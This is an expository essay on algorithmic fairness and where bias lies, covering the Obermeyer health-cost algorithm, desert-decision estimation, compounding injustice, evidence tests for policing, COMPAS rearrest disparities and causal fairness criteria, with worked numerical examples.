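N, or noise, is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. B, or bias in the statistical sense, is the error from using a type of model that cannot fit the group well. V, or variance, is the error from learning from a limited sample, which may happen to contain unusual people. More examples of a group reduce V, a more flexible model reduces B, and only new kinds of information reduce N. If childcare strongly affects women's job prospects but the files omit it, adding another 10,000 women's files will not make up for the omission.

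Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' errors without using new information or making worse predictions than it could. They assume the recorded outcomes are correct. But if reviewers underrate women, a larger sample only helps the model reproduce that mistake more accurately.

### Which biases depend on use?

In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) examined 17 systems and sorted their biases into three categories. One category, preexisting bias, comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. For example, a program that assesses loan applications might mark down people from poor neighbourhoods because its designers or clients want to avoid them.

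Technical bias comes from a system's design. The airline reservation systems Sabre and Apollo favoured journeys that stayed with one airline and showed only two to five flights on each screen. Travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so airlines lower on the list were at a serious disadvantage.

Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not plan for. For example, a bank might install a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

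Only emergent bias needs a context of use. Friedman and Nissenbaum think an inspector can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when a system is new, but they also hold that systematic discrimination is bias only if it comes with an unfair outcome. A software error made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and at least 28 people died as a result. Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count the error as bias because it involved no unfairness.

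The two positions are consistent if a biased design is like a weak bridge. An engineer can find the weakness before anyone crosses, but it is a weakness because the bridge could collapse under people who do. In this sense data can be biased before anyone acts on them, but the reason for calling them biased is what would happen if someone did.

Stinson finds the categories too coarse. Street Bump, a smartphone app, detects potholes as people drive and reports them to the city, which uses the reports to plan repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they send more reports. The difference could come from an existing inequality, the app's dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between its actual users and the ones its designers had in mind. Stinson proposes asking separately where in a system the bias is and who is responsible for it. A fault in a dataset does not show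 whether the people who collected it were careless.

### A health programme that measured need by cost

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

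The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost to the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

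Whether the cost records are biased depends on what they are supposed to measure. Even if they were correct to the dollar, and would have been useful to an insurer planning its budget, they were bad data for judging who needed help.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the target:

| What the model predicts | Black share of highest-risk group | Highest-risk group's share of all costs | Highest-risk group's share of all active chronic conditions |
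|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target almost doubles the Black share of the highest-risk group but changes the other columns much less. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could reasonably have chosen any of the three targets.

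The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to use a better target in a later version.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group asking it to prove that its algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Milliman (2020), another maker of risk scores, applied Obermeyer and colleagues' definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of it. A New York State Legislature bill, *A. 11048*, would make insurers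 certify that the algorithms they use to review treatment, and the training data, "have minimized the risk of bias". Certifying the data alone could have missed the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found, since it lay in the choice to use cost as a measure of need.

The 84% figure describes the level of illness among people with the same score, not how much anyone's health improved. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. As with job training, that may not be true.

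### Estimating the decisions people deserved

Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost because the hospital also had records of illness, but an employer has no record of which applicants deserved an interview. In *Identifying the desert decision rule*, the statisticians Zhang, Ying and Miao propose estimating the deserved decision from the biased ones. They call it the "desert decision" and define it as the one a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities.

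The method makes three assumptions. The first is that people who differ only in race deserve the same decision. The second is that employers never favour an undeserving Black applicant or reject a deserving White one. The third is that some feature, such as the quality of a résumé, affects which decision applicants deserve but not how often employers depart from that decision.

Let τ be the share of applicants at a given quality level who deserve a callback. Let α be the share of deserving Black applicants whom employers reject, and β the share of undeserving White applicants whom they call back. The callback rates are then

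Black applicants: τ(1 − α)

White applicants: τ + (1 − τ)β.

Strong and weak résumés each give two equations, and the four equations have four unknowns: α, β and a value of τ for each quality level. Suppose employers call back 30% of strong and 12% of weak Black applicants, and 55% of strong and 28% of weak White applicants. Discrimination reduces both Black rates by the same proportion, so strong applicants must deserve a callback 2.5 times as often as weak ones. Employers reject 45% of strong and 72% of weak White applicants, so by the same reasoning strong applicants must deserve rejection 0.625 times as often as weak ones. Both conditions hold only if 50% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones deserve a callback. Employers therefore reject 40% of deserving Black applicants and call back 10% of undeserving White ones.

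Zhang and colleagues apply the method to an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with 4,870 invented résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The method estimates that 1.6% of the decisions were undeserved, mainly because employers rejected deserving Black applicants. Discrimination was especially high in a group of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all applying for sales jobs. A model trained in the usual way to predict the recorded callbacks would reject 65% of the résumés with Black-sounding names that the new method would select.

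The 1.6% figure can be calculated without the full method. If race does not affect what people deserve and errors run in one direction, the gap of 3.2 percentage points consists entirely of undeserved rejections of Black applicants and undeserved callbacks for White ones. Half the résumés had each type of name, so the overall share of wrong decisions is half the gap, or 1.6%. Information about résumé quality is needed to divide that total between discrimination and favouritism, and to find where each is concentrated.

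The results depend heavily on the one-directional assumption. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues let 10% of undeserving people in the disadvantaged group succeed and 10% of deserving people in the advantaged group fail. Intervals that should have contained the true degree of unfairness 95% of the time did so only about 84% of the time.

The method also probably does not identify what people deserve. Suppose employers ignore race but call back only applicants who list golf as a hobby. If names are assigned at random, callback rates are equal across races, so the method detects no unfairness and classifies the golfers as deserving. Zhang and colleagues accept that ignoring race is not enough to make a decision deserved, since a coin toss also ignores race. Their estimate is closer to the decision employers would have made by their own standards without racial bias. That would still be a better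 target than the recorded decision.

### A flawed dataset in a drawer

A defender of the impact account can accept all of this and still ask whom the data have wronged. If the employment office compiles a file that underrates every mother but never opens it, no mother loses a training place. The defender would conclude that the file is badly made but has wronged no one.

The size of a flaw is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Coots and colleagues compare two models for deciding whom to screen for diabetes. The one without race underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Yet adding race would change the advice for only 6% of people and increase the estimated benefit of screening by 0.2%. Most of the people whose advice changes are near the cut-off, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening are about equal. These estimates use a simplified measure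 of benefit and leave out the possible harms of using race.

The critic can reply that the file was faulty before anyone used it. If a new caseworker correctly applies a sensible rule to it, mothers will lose places through no fault of the caseworker or the rule. The office wrongs the mothers when it turns them away, because of a fault that was already in the file.

Some data also record earlier wrongs. A supervisor who gives a woman a low rating because she is a woman treats her unfairly, even if nobody ever trains a model on the ratings. The impact account can explain this unfairness if she loses a promotion or a pay rise because of the rating, since the rating is a decision with effects of its own. The output-only claim cannot explain it, because the rating is not the output of any later system. By contrast, a survey that happens to include too few women need not have wronged anybody,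 though using it may wrong someone later.

People can therefore agree about when a wrong occurs and still disagree about where to repair the system. In the health programme, unequal access to care was an earlier, separate injustice. The fault arose when the developer chose cost as the measure of need, and the wrong occurred when sicker patients missed out on help. Doctors had a chance to correct the fault at that stage, since they decided whether to enrol many of the patients, but their judgement corrected very little. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%, so a better target would have done more than the doctors' judgement did.

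Coots and colleagues judge algorithms entirely by their consequences, but they still tell developers to check the prediction target for bias. These positions are consistent because changing the data or the target may be the most effective way to change what happens to people.

Sometimes it is better to leave an accurate score alone and change the decision. Doctors estimate kidney function with equations that used to adjust for race. Critics said the adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they were and kept them from getting transplants, and many hospitals dropped it. According to Coots and colleagues, the adjusted estimates had been largely accurate, and the unadjusted ones made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. Since doctors also use the estimates to diagnose kidney disease and prescribe drugs, this could lead to unnecessary treatment. Coots and colleagues think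 policymakers who want more equal access to transplants should openly change the allocation rules instead of distorting the estimate. A newer equation replaces race with a blood marker and is about equally accurate for Black and non-Black patients.

### When the data are sound

Stinson argues that LeCun's remark is incomplete because a system built on good data can still be biased. The main example is from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. A model adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever achieved the top grade, the model could not award it to anyone there, however good their work. Pupils at state schools in poor areas lost marks on average, while those at private schools gained. Stinson blames the model, since the exam records were complete and arguably less biased than the teachers'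 grades. More records of the same kind would not have helped a brilliant pupil at a school with poor results.

A goal can also favour one group even when every fact is correct. Stinson discusses a standard method for sorting data points into clusters, which places the cluster centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centre. Suppose a city used this method to site two job centres. Two towns, ten kilometres apart, have 450 jobseekers each, and a village fifteen kilometres beyond the second town has 100. Putting a centre in each town gives a total distance of 1,500 kilometres, all of it travelled by the villagers. Putting one in the village and one in either town gives 4,500, so the method leaves the village without a centre. A planner with the same map who cared more about the worst-served group would put a centre in the village, and the townspeople would travel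 only five kilometres on average.

Stinson makes the same point about maximising average accuracy, which many developers treat as the obvious goal. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020) gives the example of a majority who hire tutors for a college entrance exam and report only their best score, and a minority who do neither. The same score then means different things in the two groups. If one formula has to serve both, the one with the fewest errors overall will fit the majority, simply because there are more of them.

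Whether a design choice is unfair can depend on circumstances outside the system. School boards around Toronto used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes in 2020, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons. Stinson once supervised a university exam that also divided students by surname, and all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. Their room had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the sorting did not disadvantage them.

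## Can injustice in the world make an accurate system unfair?

Suppose every file at the employment office is correct, and women still face a higher risk of long-term unemployment because local employers discriminate against them. An accurate model will give women higher risk scores on average, and there are no errors in the data to correct. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) distinguishes this situation from injustice that makes records inaccurate. Hellman expects such inaccuracies to decline as institutions get better at collecting data, but better data would not improve the women's prospects.

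### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 article on risk assessment in American criminal justice, argues that the racial inequality in these assessments comes from prediction itself. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, because anyone who makes a prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate prediction of arrests will give Black people a higher average risk, whether a judge or a computer makes it.

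Mayson thinks the popular remedies either make predictions less accurate or abandon algorithms altogether. Removing race and everything correlated with it cannot eliminate the disparity without making the predictions worse. Requiring equal numbers of high-risk labels also makes them worse. Suppose 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants have a 50% chance of arrest, and everyone else has a 10% chance. If a court must label 25 people in each group as high risk, it will give that label to five white defendants with a 10% chance and withhold it from five Black defendants with a 50% chance. Abandoning algorithms leaves judges to make predictions from the same unequal past, and she expects their predictions to be just as unequal but harder to inspect.

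Mayson wants officials to decide which risk would justify their actions before they measure it. If they care about serious crime, they should not predict "any arrest" just because arrests are easier to count. If no data fairly represent serious crime, they have no basis for predicting it or for using such a prediction to justify coercion. If the data are fair, officials should keep the prediction and change their response, offering support instead of restraint whenever possible. A defender of the impact account can accept most of this advice, since the remedy lies in how officials use a score.

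### Compounding an injustice

Hellman argues that acting on an accurate prediction can wrong someone, which does not follow from Mayson's explanation of why accurate predictions reproduce inequality. In one of Hellman's examples, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge her more, so the abuse will cost her money as well as hurting her physically and emotionally.

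On Hellman's definition, someone compounds an injustice if they take the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and their action makes the resulting harm worse. They don't have to care about the injustice. An employer who rejects an applicant for lacking skills compounds an injustice if the applicant lacks them because the state unjustly underfunded her school.

Hellman thinks this gives a decision-maker a reason not to act, but other reasons can outweigh it. She believes the insurer should not charge Amy more. But an insurer that spread the cost across all its customers might lose them to cheaper rivals, so a law binding every insurer may be needed. For employers and lenders, the principle may make a difference only when an applicant falls slightly short. Decision-makers should go by the best evidence they have and do not need proof that injustice caused an applicant's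 disadvantage. The more likely it is that injustice was the cause, the stronger the reason not to act.

Using different information may not make the system fairer. Hellman imagines a lender who knows that racial discrimination has lowered many applicants' salaries and therefore uses machine learning to replace salary with credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too. A developer who wants to avoid the problem has to look specifically for predictors that injustice has affected less. In the published version of the paper, Hellman (2023) notes that more accurate data "will not mitigate this unfairness".

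Her principle is incompatible with the output-only claim, because an injustice has to happen before anyone can compound it. Amy has a complaint against her abuser no matter what the insurer charges, and Aliyah has one against the state even if she never applies for a job.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2021) doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that refuses early release to prisoners whose personality tests show a propensity for violence. One prisoner would have tested differently if nobody had abused him as a child. By Hellman's definition, the state compounds the abuse. But the trait would predict violence whatever caused it, and Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their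 situation.

Eidelson gives two other explanations for the appeal of Amy's case. The insurer makes someone who is already badly off worse off, and by using the abuse to set a price, it may seem to accept the abuse as tolerable. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also argues that the complaint that COMPAS compounds injustice is appealing partly because of a different duty. Hellman has replied to Eidelson that they may simply have different intuitions. The personality test is a hard case for her, since ignoring it would mean treating two equally dangerous prisoners differently because of how each became dangerous.

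Eidelson's own objection to accurate selection is about its future effects. When disadvantage is correlated with race, employers start to treat race as a sign of low skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then concentrate the damage. Choosing the applicants who would perform best sustains this pattern, even if everyone's performance could be predicted perfectly. Eidelson would object just as strongly if the pattern had arisen without injustice. But if relaxing a bank's lending criteria would leave many new Black borrowers bankrupt, the same concern could favour the stricter criteria.

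On the impact account, this is a reason to be concerned about gaps between racial groups in particular, though Eidelson accepts that it does not give each rejected applicant a personal complaint.

### Two ways of sending patrols

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that the history behind the evidence matters too. They compare two systems that tell police where to patrol. One predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and searches nearby footage for suspects when someone reports a violent crime. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common, so innocent residents there face more stops, searches and shootings. Yet Loi and colleagues think the system based on crime records is less fair.

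They argue that existing theories cannot explain why. Race influences where both systems send patrols, and both add to the burdens of people already harmed by injustice. It also does not help to compare how well a model performs for advantaged and disadvantaged groups, as the philosophers Lazar and Stone do, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

Loi and colleagues propose a test of the evidence instead:

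1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

In their example, crime records are informative because of past injustice. Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, contributed to segregation, which led to disinvestment, poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty, and these led to crime. Without those injustices, past crime would probably say little about where future crime will occur, so the records fail the test. Footage is informative because a camera captures what happens in front of it, which would be equally true in a just society.

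Suppose violent crime occurs on 50% of nights in districts with bad records and 10% of nights elsewhere. A district's record then helps predict crime, but it wouldn't in a just society where every district had the same risk. Suppose also that footage indicates a crime on 90% of nights when there is one and 1% of nights when there is not. Footage is then 90 times as likely to indicate a crime on a night with one as on a night without one, in both societies.

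Crime records can also pass this test, so it does not rule out all predictive policing. Pickpockets work at busy stations because crowds distract people, and they would do so even in a just society. A series of burglaries on one block can likewise justify extra patrols there for the next few nights.

### Punishing and helping

Evidence that fails the test still has legitimate uses. Loi and colleagues want officials to be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people, but they think the failure strengthens the case for using it to help. A city could respond to crime records with better street lighting or community mediation instead of more searches. At the employment office, if discrimination explains women's higher risk scores, the office has an extra reason to offer them training and should hesitate to give up on them.

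Their medical examples show how the test differs from Hellman's principle. Suppose a hospital has too little of a drug and considers refusing it to patients who would benefit less:

| Why the patient would benefit less | Would this still predict less benefit in a just society? | Would refusal compound an injustice? |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant | Yes | No |
| Diabetes, partly caused by poor access to healthy food and preventive care | Yes | Yes |
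| Unstable housing, which makes it hard to attend appointments and store medicine | No | Yes |

The hospital can help a patient with unstable housing by providing transport or a place to live, but no such help would make the drug work better in a patient with diabetes. Loi and colleagues conclude that refusing the drug is harder to defend when housing is the obstacle. The impact account can support the same conclusion, because one available decision, treatment with support, would do more good than refusal.

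It is less clear that injustice should give someone a stronger claim to help. Suppose two people have the same risk of diabetes and would benefit equally from a prevention programme, but one person's risk comes from genes and the other's from years of disinvestment in their neighbourhood. Loi and colleagues see an additional reason to help the second person. Eidelson's treatment of the prisoner suggests that the hospital owes both people the same help.

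Punishment and help can also be hard to tell apart. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that residents may experience police as helpful neighbours or as an outside force watching them. Whether crime records are an acceptable basis for sending a patrol therefore depends partly on what the officers do when they arrive.

### Are the outputs really the same?

The two policing systems send patrols to the same neighbourhoods, but not necessarily on the same nights. If only one system is unfair, the difference could therefore lie in their decisions. In the numerical example, sending a patrol to a district with a bad record every night for 100 nights means 50 patrols on nights without violent crime. The cameras would trigger about 45 patrols on nights with a violent crime and, on average, fewer than one in total on the nights without.

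Loi and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before crime records can trigger a patrol, so that both systems have the same false positive rate. They think the records would still seem less fair. But if police have only a district's record to go on, they cannot tell a violent night from a quiet one. They could match the cameras' 1% false positive rate only by patrolling on about one night in 100. They would then miss almost every crime, so equalising one kind of error would make the systems' other effects less alike.

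The effects of the patrols and the cameras may differ more over time. Police on extra patrols can record more crime, which then justifies more patrols. The cameras avoid this loop if the system does not learn from its own arrests, but they depend on people reporting crimes, and residents who distrust the police may report fewer. A defender of the impact account can therefore attribute much of the apparent difference in fairness to these different effects.

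We can test this explanation by imagining crime records so informative that both systems send the same patrols on the same nights, with the same effects on each person. If using the records still seems less fair, the impact account is incomplete, because the effects do not differ. But this intuition is weaker than the original one, and people who do not share it have little reason to accept the test.

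Even then, the output-only claim could hold in this case. Its defender could say that the unfairness lies in the decision to send a patrol for a tainted reason, just as rejecting a woman because of her sex is unfair even if she would have been rejected anyway. The test also concerns use, and Loi and colleagues do not say that an unused crime map wrongs anyone. The redlining in their example is the stronger challenge to the claim, because it was unjust long before anyone built a policing system.

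### Which world is nearby?

Someone applying the test must decide which injustices to remove, and when. If redlining had never happened, people might live in different places and crime might be spread more evenly. If instead its remaining effects on lending ended tomorrow, poor neighbourhoods would still be poor, and their crime records would remain informative for years. Loi and colleagues have in mind the world where redlining never happened, but that world differs from ours in so many ways that it is hardly "nearby".

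They reply that reasonable confidence about such a world, based on evidence and causal theories, is enough, and that nobody needs certainty. In a just society, witnesses could still describe suspects, but postcodes would probably be much less useful for predicting who repays loans. These examples are persuasive, but criminal history, which many risk tools rely on, is a harder case. Loi and colleagues think it could lose its predictive value if the pressures that lead people to reoffend result from injustice. Eidelson thinks the link between criminal history and reoffending "would surely emerge" without such injustice.

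In a just society, the link between past convictions and future crime might well weaken without disappearing. Suppose 50% of people with a past conviction and 20% of others now commit a crime, and in a just society the figures would be 30% and 15%. A conviction would still be informative, so it seems to pass the test. Yet Loi and colleagues hold that neighbourhood crime records fail because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard a conviction would fail too. To be usable, the test needs a threshold for how much of the evidence's value must remain in a just society.

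### Rearrests among people with the same score

Researchers can check whether a risk score accounts for racial differences in what happens to people in our society, although no dataset shows what would happen in a just one. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, did this for 8,690 defendants in the COMPAS data, following each from release until rearrest, return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. The median potential follow-up was 27 months.

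Within each risk group, the analysis compared the number of rearrests in each race with the number expected if race made no difference, given how many people were still free. Shuffling the race labels 2,000 times then showed how large a difference chance could produce.

| COMPAS risk group | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
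| Low (1–4) | 409 of 2,362 (17%) | 492 of 2,179 (23%) | Yes, from day 270 |
| Medium (5–7) | 252 of 799 (32%) | 547 of 1,538 (36%) | No |
| High (8–10) | 147 of 396 (37%) | 563 of 1,416 (40%) | No |

Han and colleagues found no significant racial disparity in rearrests within any risk group during roughly the first nine months. After that, Black defendants in the low-risk group had significantly more rearrests than white defendants in the group, and the gap in the estimated probability of rearrest reached 6.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other recorded characteristics, the Black defendants' rearrest rate at any given time was about 25% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 43%).

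The gap became detectable at nine months, but it may have begun earlier. Few people are rearrested in the first weeks, so a small early difference would be hard to see. The medium-risk and high-risk groups also contain fewer people, and the lack of a significant result does not show that their rearrest rates are equal.

Han and colleagues checked the low-risk result in several ways. It held when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, so it does not arise merely because Black defendants had higher scores within the low-risk group. It also held when they moved a random 10% of low-risk Black defendants into the medium group and 10% of medium-risk white defendants into the low group, a change that should shrink the gap.

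Han and colleagues conclude that the score alone does not account for the racial difference in rearrests. Their conclusion relies on the assumption that race does not directly make anyone reoffend sooner, given social conditions and the score. They suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and support as possible causes, but the dataset does not record these. Police might also watch Black defendants more closely after release, which would increase their rearrests even if they offended no more than others.

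Some causes outside the score, such as judges' decisions, may still be part of the justice system. Han and colleagues use the risk group as a stand-in for officials' decisions, but judges can treat people with the same score differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Albright showing that judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. The COMPAS study cannot separate the effects of such decisions from those of housing or policing.

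Low-scoring Black defendants were rearrested more often, so making a score mean the same thing for both races would require raising some Black defendants' scores. Courts could respond by detaining more of these defendants because of conditions they may not have caused. Han and colleagues instead propose extending housing, employment and other re-entry support to low-risk defendants, who might otherwise receive little help. They cite a field experiment in which encouraging people to use such services reduced rearrests, with the largest benefit among Black participants.

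## Does it matter whether race or sex caused the decision?

Han and colleagues found a racial difference in rearrests that the COMPAS score does not explain, but this doesn't show that race changed how any official treated a defendant. To find out whether it did, an auditor needs a causal fairness criterion, which tests whether a protected attribute caused a prediction or decision. There are several such criteria, and they differ in which causal paths from the attribute to the decision matter.

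### A bank that marks women down

Suppose a bank lends money to people who want to start a business. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let X be an applicant's income in thousands of dollars. Local employers pay women $10,000 less than equally able men, so

X = 50 − 10A + U,

where U is everything else that affects income. For both sexes, U ranges evenly from −25 to 25. The bank deducts five more points from women's scores,

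R = X − 5A,

and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Half the men and a fifth of the women get a loan.

The total effect of sex on the decision is the loan rate if every applicant were a woman, minus the loan rate if every applicant were a man:

total effect = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)).

Here it is 20% − 50%, or −30 percentage points. This equals the observed gap between women and men, but the two would differ if, for example, high-earning women mostly applied to another bank.

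To divide the total into parts, let D(a, X(a′)) be the decision about someone whom the bank treats as having sex a, but who has the income they would have had with sex a′. Then

direct effect = P(D(1, X(0)) = 1) − P(D(0, X(0)) = 1),

indirect effect = P(D(0, X(1)) = 1) − P(D(0, X(0)) = 1).

If the bank deducted five points from people with men's incomes, 40% would get a loan, so the direct effect is −10 percentage points. If it deducted nothing from people with women's incomes, 30% would get one, so the indirect effect is −20 percentage points. The two effects add up to the total here because the equations are so simple, but they don't always.

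How much of the total is discrimination depends on whether the bank may take income into account. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* calls a variable "resolving" if a protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If income is a resolving variable, only the five-point deduction is objectionable, but otherwise all 30 points are.

### Names and other proxies

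Now suppose the bank removes sex from its form but deducts five points from anyone with a woman's first name. Let N be 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. Suppose also that $4,000 of the pay gap arises because employers react to women's names, and $6,000 has other causes:

X = 50 − 6A − 4N + U, and R = X − 5N.

A score is free of proxy discrimination based on names if changing everyone's name would leave the distribution of scores the same:

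P(R | do(N = 1)) = P(R | do(N = 0)).

This bank fails the criterion because a woman's name lowers an applicant's score by nine points. The bank deducts five for the name itself, and the applicant loses the other four because the name lowers her pay. If the bank ignored names, she would still lose those four points. To pass while using income, the bank would have to add four points for a woman's name. The other $6,000 of the pay gap would still lower women's scores, which the criterion allows.

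An experiment that changed the names on the bank's forms would reveal only the five-point deduction, because a new name doesn't change what the applicant has already earned.

### The same person with a different sex

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for individuals. A score is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every score r and every other attribute a′,

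P(R with A set to a = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R with A set to a′ = r | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, first as they are and then as they would have been. Take a woman who earns $47,000 and applies to the original bank, which records sex. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what is known about her. Since 47 = 50 − 10 + U, her U is 7.
2. Change her sex in the equations by setting A to 0.
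3. Recalculate everything that depends on sex. Her income becomes $57,000 and her score 57.

Her actual score is 42, so the bank's rule is not counterfactually fair. Ending the five-point deduction would raise her score to 47, still ten points below what she would have scored as a man.

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. The bank could calculate U for each applicant and lend to everyone with a U of at least 0. Half of each sex would then get a loan, and a woman would need an income of $40,000 and a man $50,000. The bank has to know an applicant's sex to apply this rule, so leaving sex off the form would make the criterion harder to meet.

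Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge that group. In a simple linear model, an insurer that uses both race and colour can distinguish aggressive driving from that group's preference for red.

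The criterion can also rule out accurate predictions. If sex affects employment, and employment affects who repays a loan, even a perfect forecast of repayment fails the criterion. Kusner and colleagues accept this because they think such a forecast reflects a world that penalises people for something beyond their control. But *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives an example where the criterion is too strict. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and so a protected attribute, but it also affects how well a person can drive, which seems fair to consider when predicting accidents.

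Path-specific fairness avoids this problem by blocking some causal routes and allowing others. An insurer could allow the route through driving ability, and the bank could block the route through pay. Someone still has to explain why one route is acceptable and the other isn't. A natural answer is that employers wrong women by underpaying them, whereas poor eyesight need not result from anyone's wrongdoing. A defender of the output-only claim cannot give this answer, because it implies that something was unfair before the bank scored anyone.

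### What a comparison of outcomes misses

Causal criteria appeal to people who think discrimination means treating someone worse because of a trait. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea through social science, computer science and American law. In a 2020 employment case, the US Supreme Court described a test that changes "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) draws on the broader intuition that people's outcomes should not depend on things outside their control, such as where they were born.

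Comparing outcomes can miss discrimination of this kind. Suppose the women who apply to the bank earn $5,000 more than the men, and the bank still deducts five points from their scores. Half of each sex then gets a loan, so there is no disparity. But without the deduction, 60% of the women would get one, so a tenth of the women who apply are refused because they are women.

A disparity can also mislead in the other direction. In 1973, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Within departments, the rates were about the same for both sexes, but a larger share of the women applied to the most selective departments. Loftus and colleagues point out that similar rates within departments do not settle whether the result was fair. The researchers who analysed the admissions concluded that socialisation and education steered women towards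 crowded, poorly funded fields. Whether department choice excuses the gap depends on how much control applicants had over that choice.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* proves that no test based only on the recorded data can determine in every case whether a decision process is discriminatory. The same statistics on people's attributes, features, scores and outcomes can come from different causal processes, only some of which are discriminatory. An auditor therefore also needs information about how the data arose.

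### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

The bank example treats sex as something we can change in an equation while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. Critics say that race, at least, can't be separated from the rest of a person in this way. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) describes the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that social practices, institutions and expectations make race what it is. On this view, it is incoherent to treat race as one cause and schooling or economic status as separate ones.

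The critics' main example is the experiment in which employers responded less often to résumés with Black-sounding names. The résumés were otherwise alike, so the usual conclusion is that race caused the difference. Phenomenal World objects that this conclusion treats race as a superficial trait and discrimination as an irrational reaction to it. If that view were right, comparing applicants called Katie and Claire would be just as interesting. Researchers compare Greg and Jamal because those names have a racial meaning. If part of being Black in the American labour market is having less chance to turn one's abilities into an impressive résumé, then a Black and a white applicant with the same résumé are not otherwise alike.

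Mossé and colleagues explain the technical side of the objection. A causal model must be modular, meaning that someone could in principle change each variable without thereby changing another. An object's colour and a bird's pecking are modular, since painting the object is not itself making the bird peck. Redness and crimson are not modular, because turning a crimson object blue also stops it being crimson. If names, schools and neighbourhoods partly constitute race, they are related to race as crimson is to red, so they cannot appear alongside it in one causal model.

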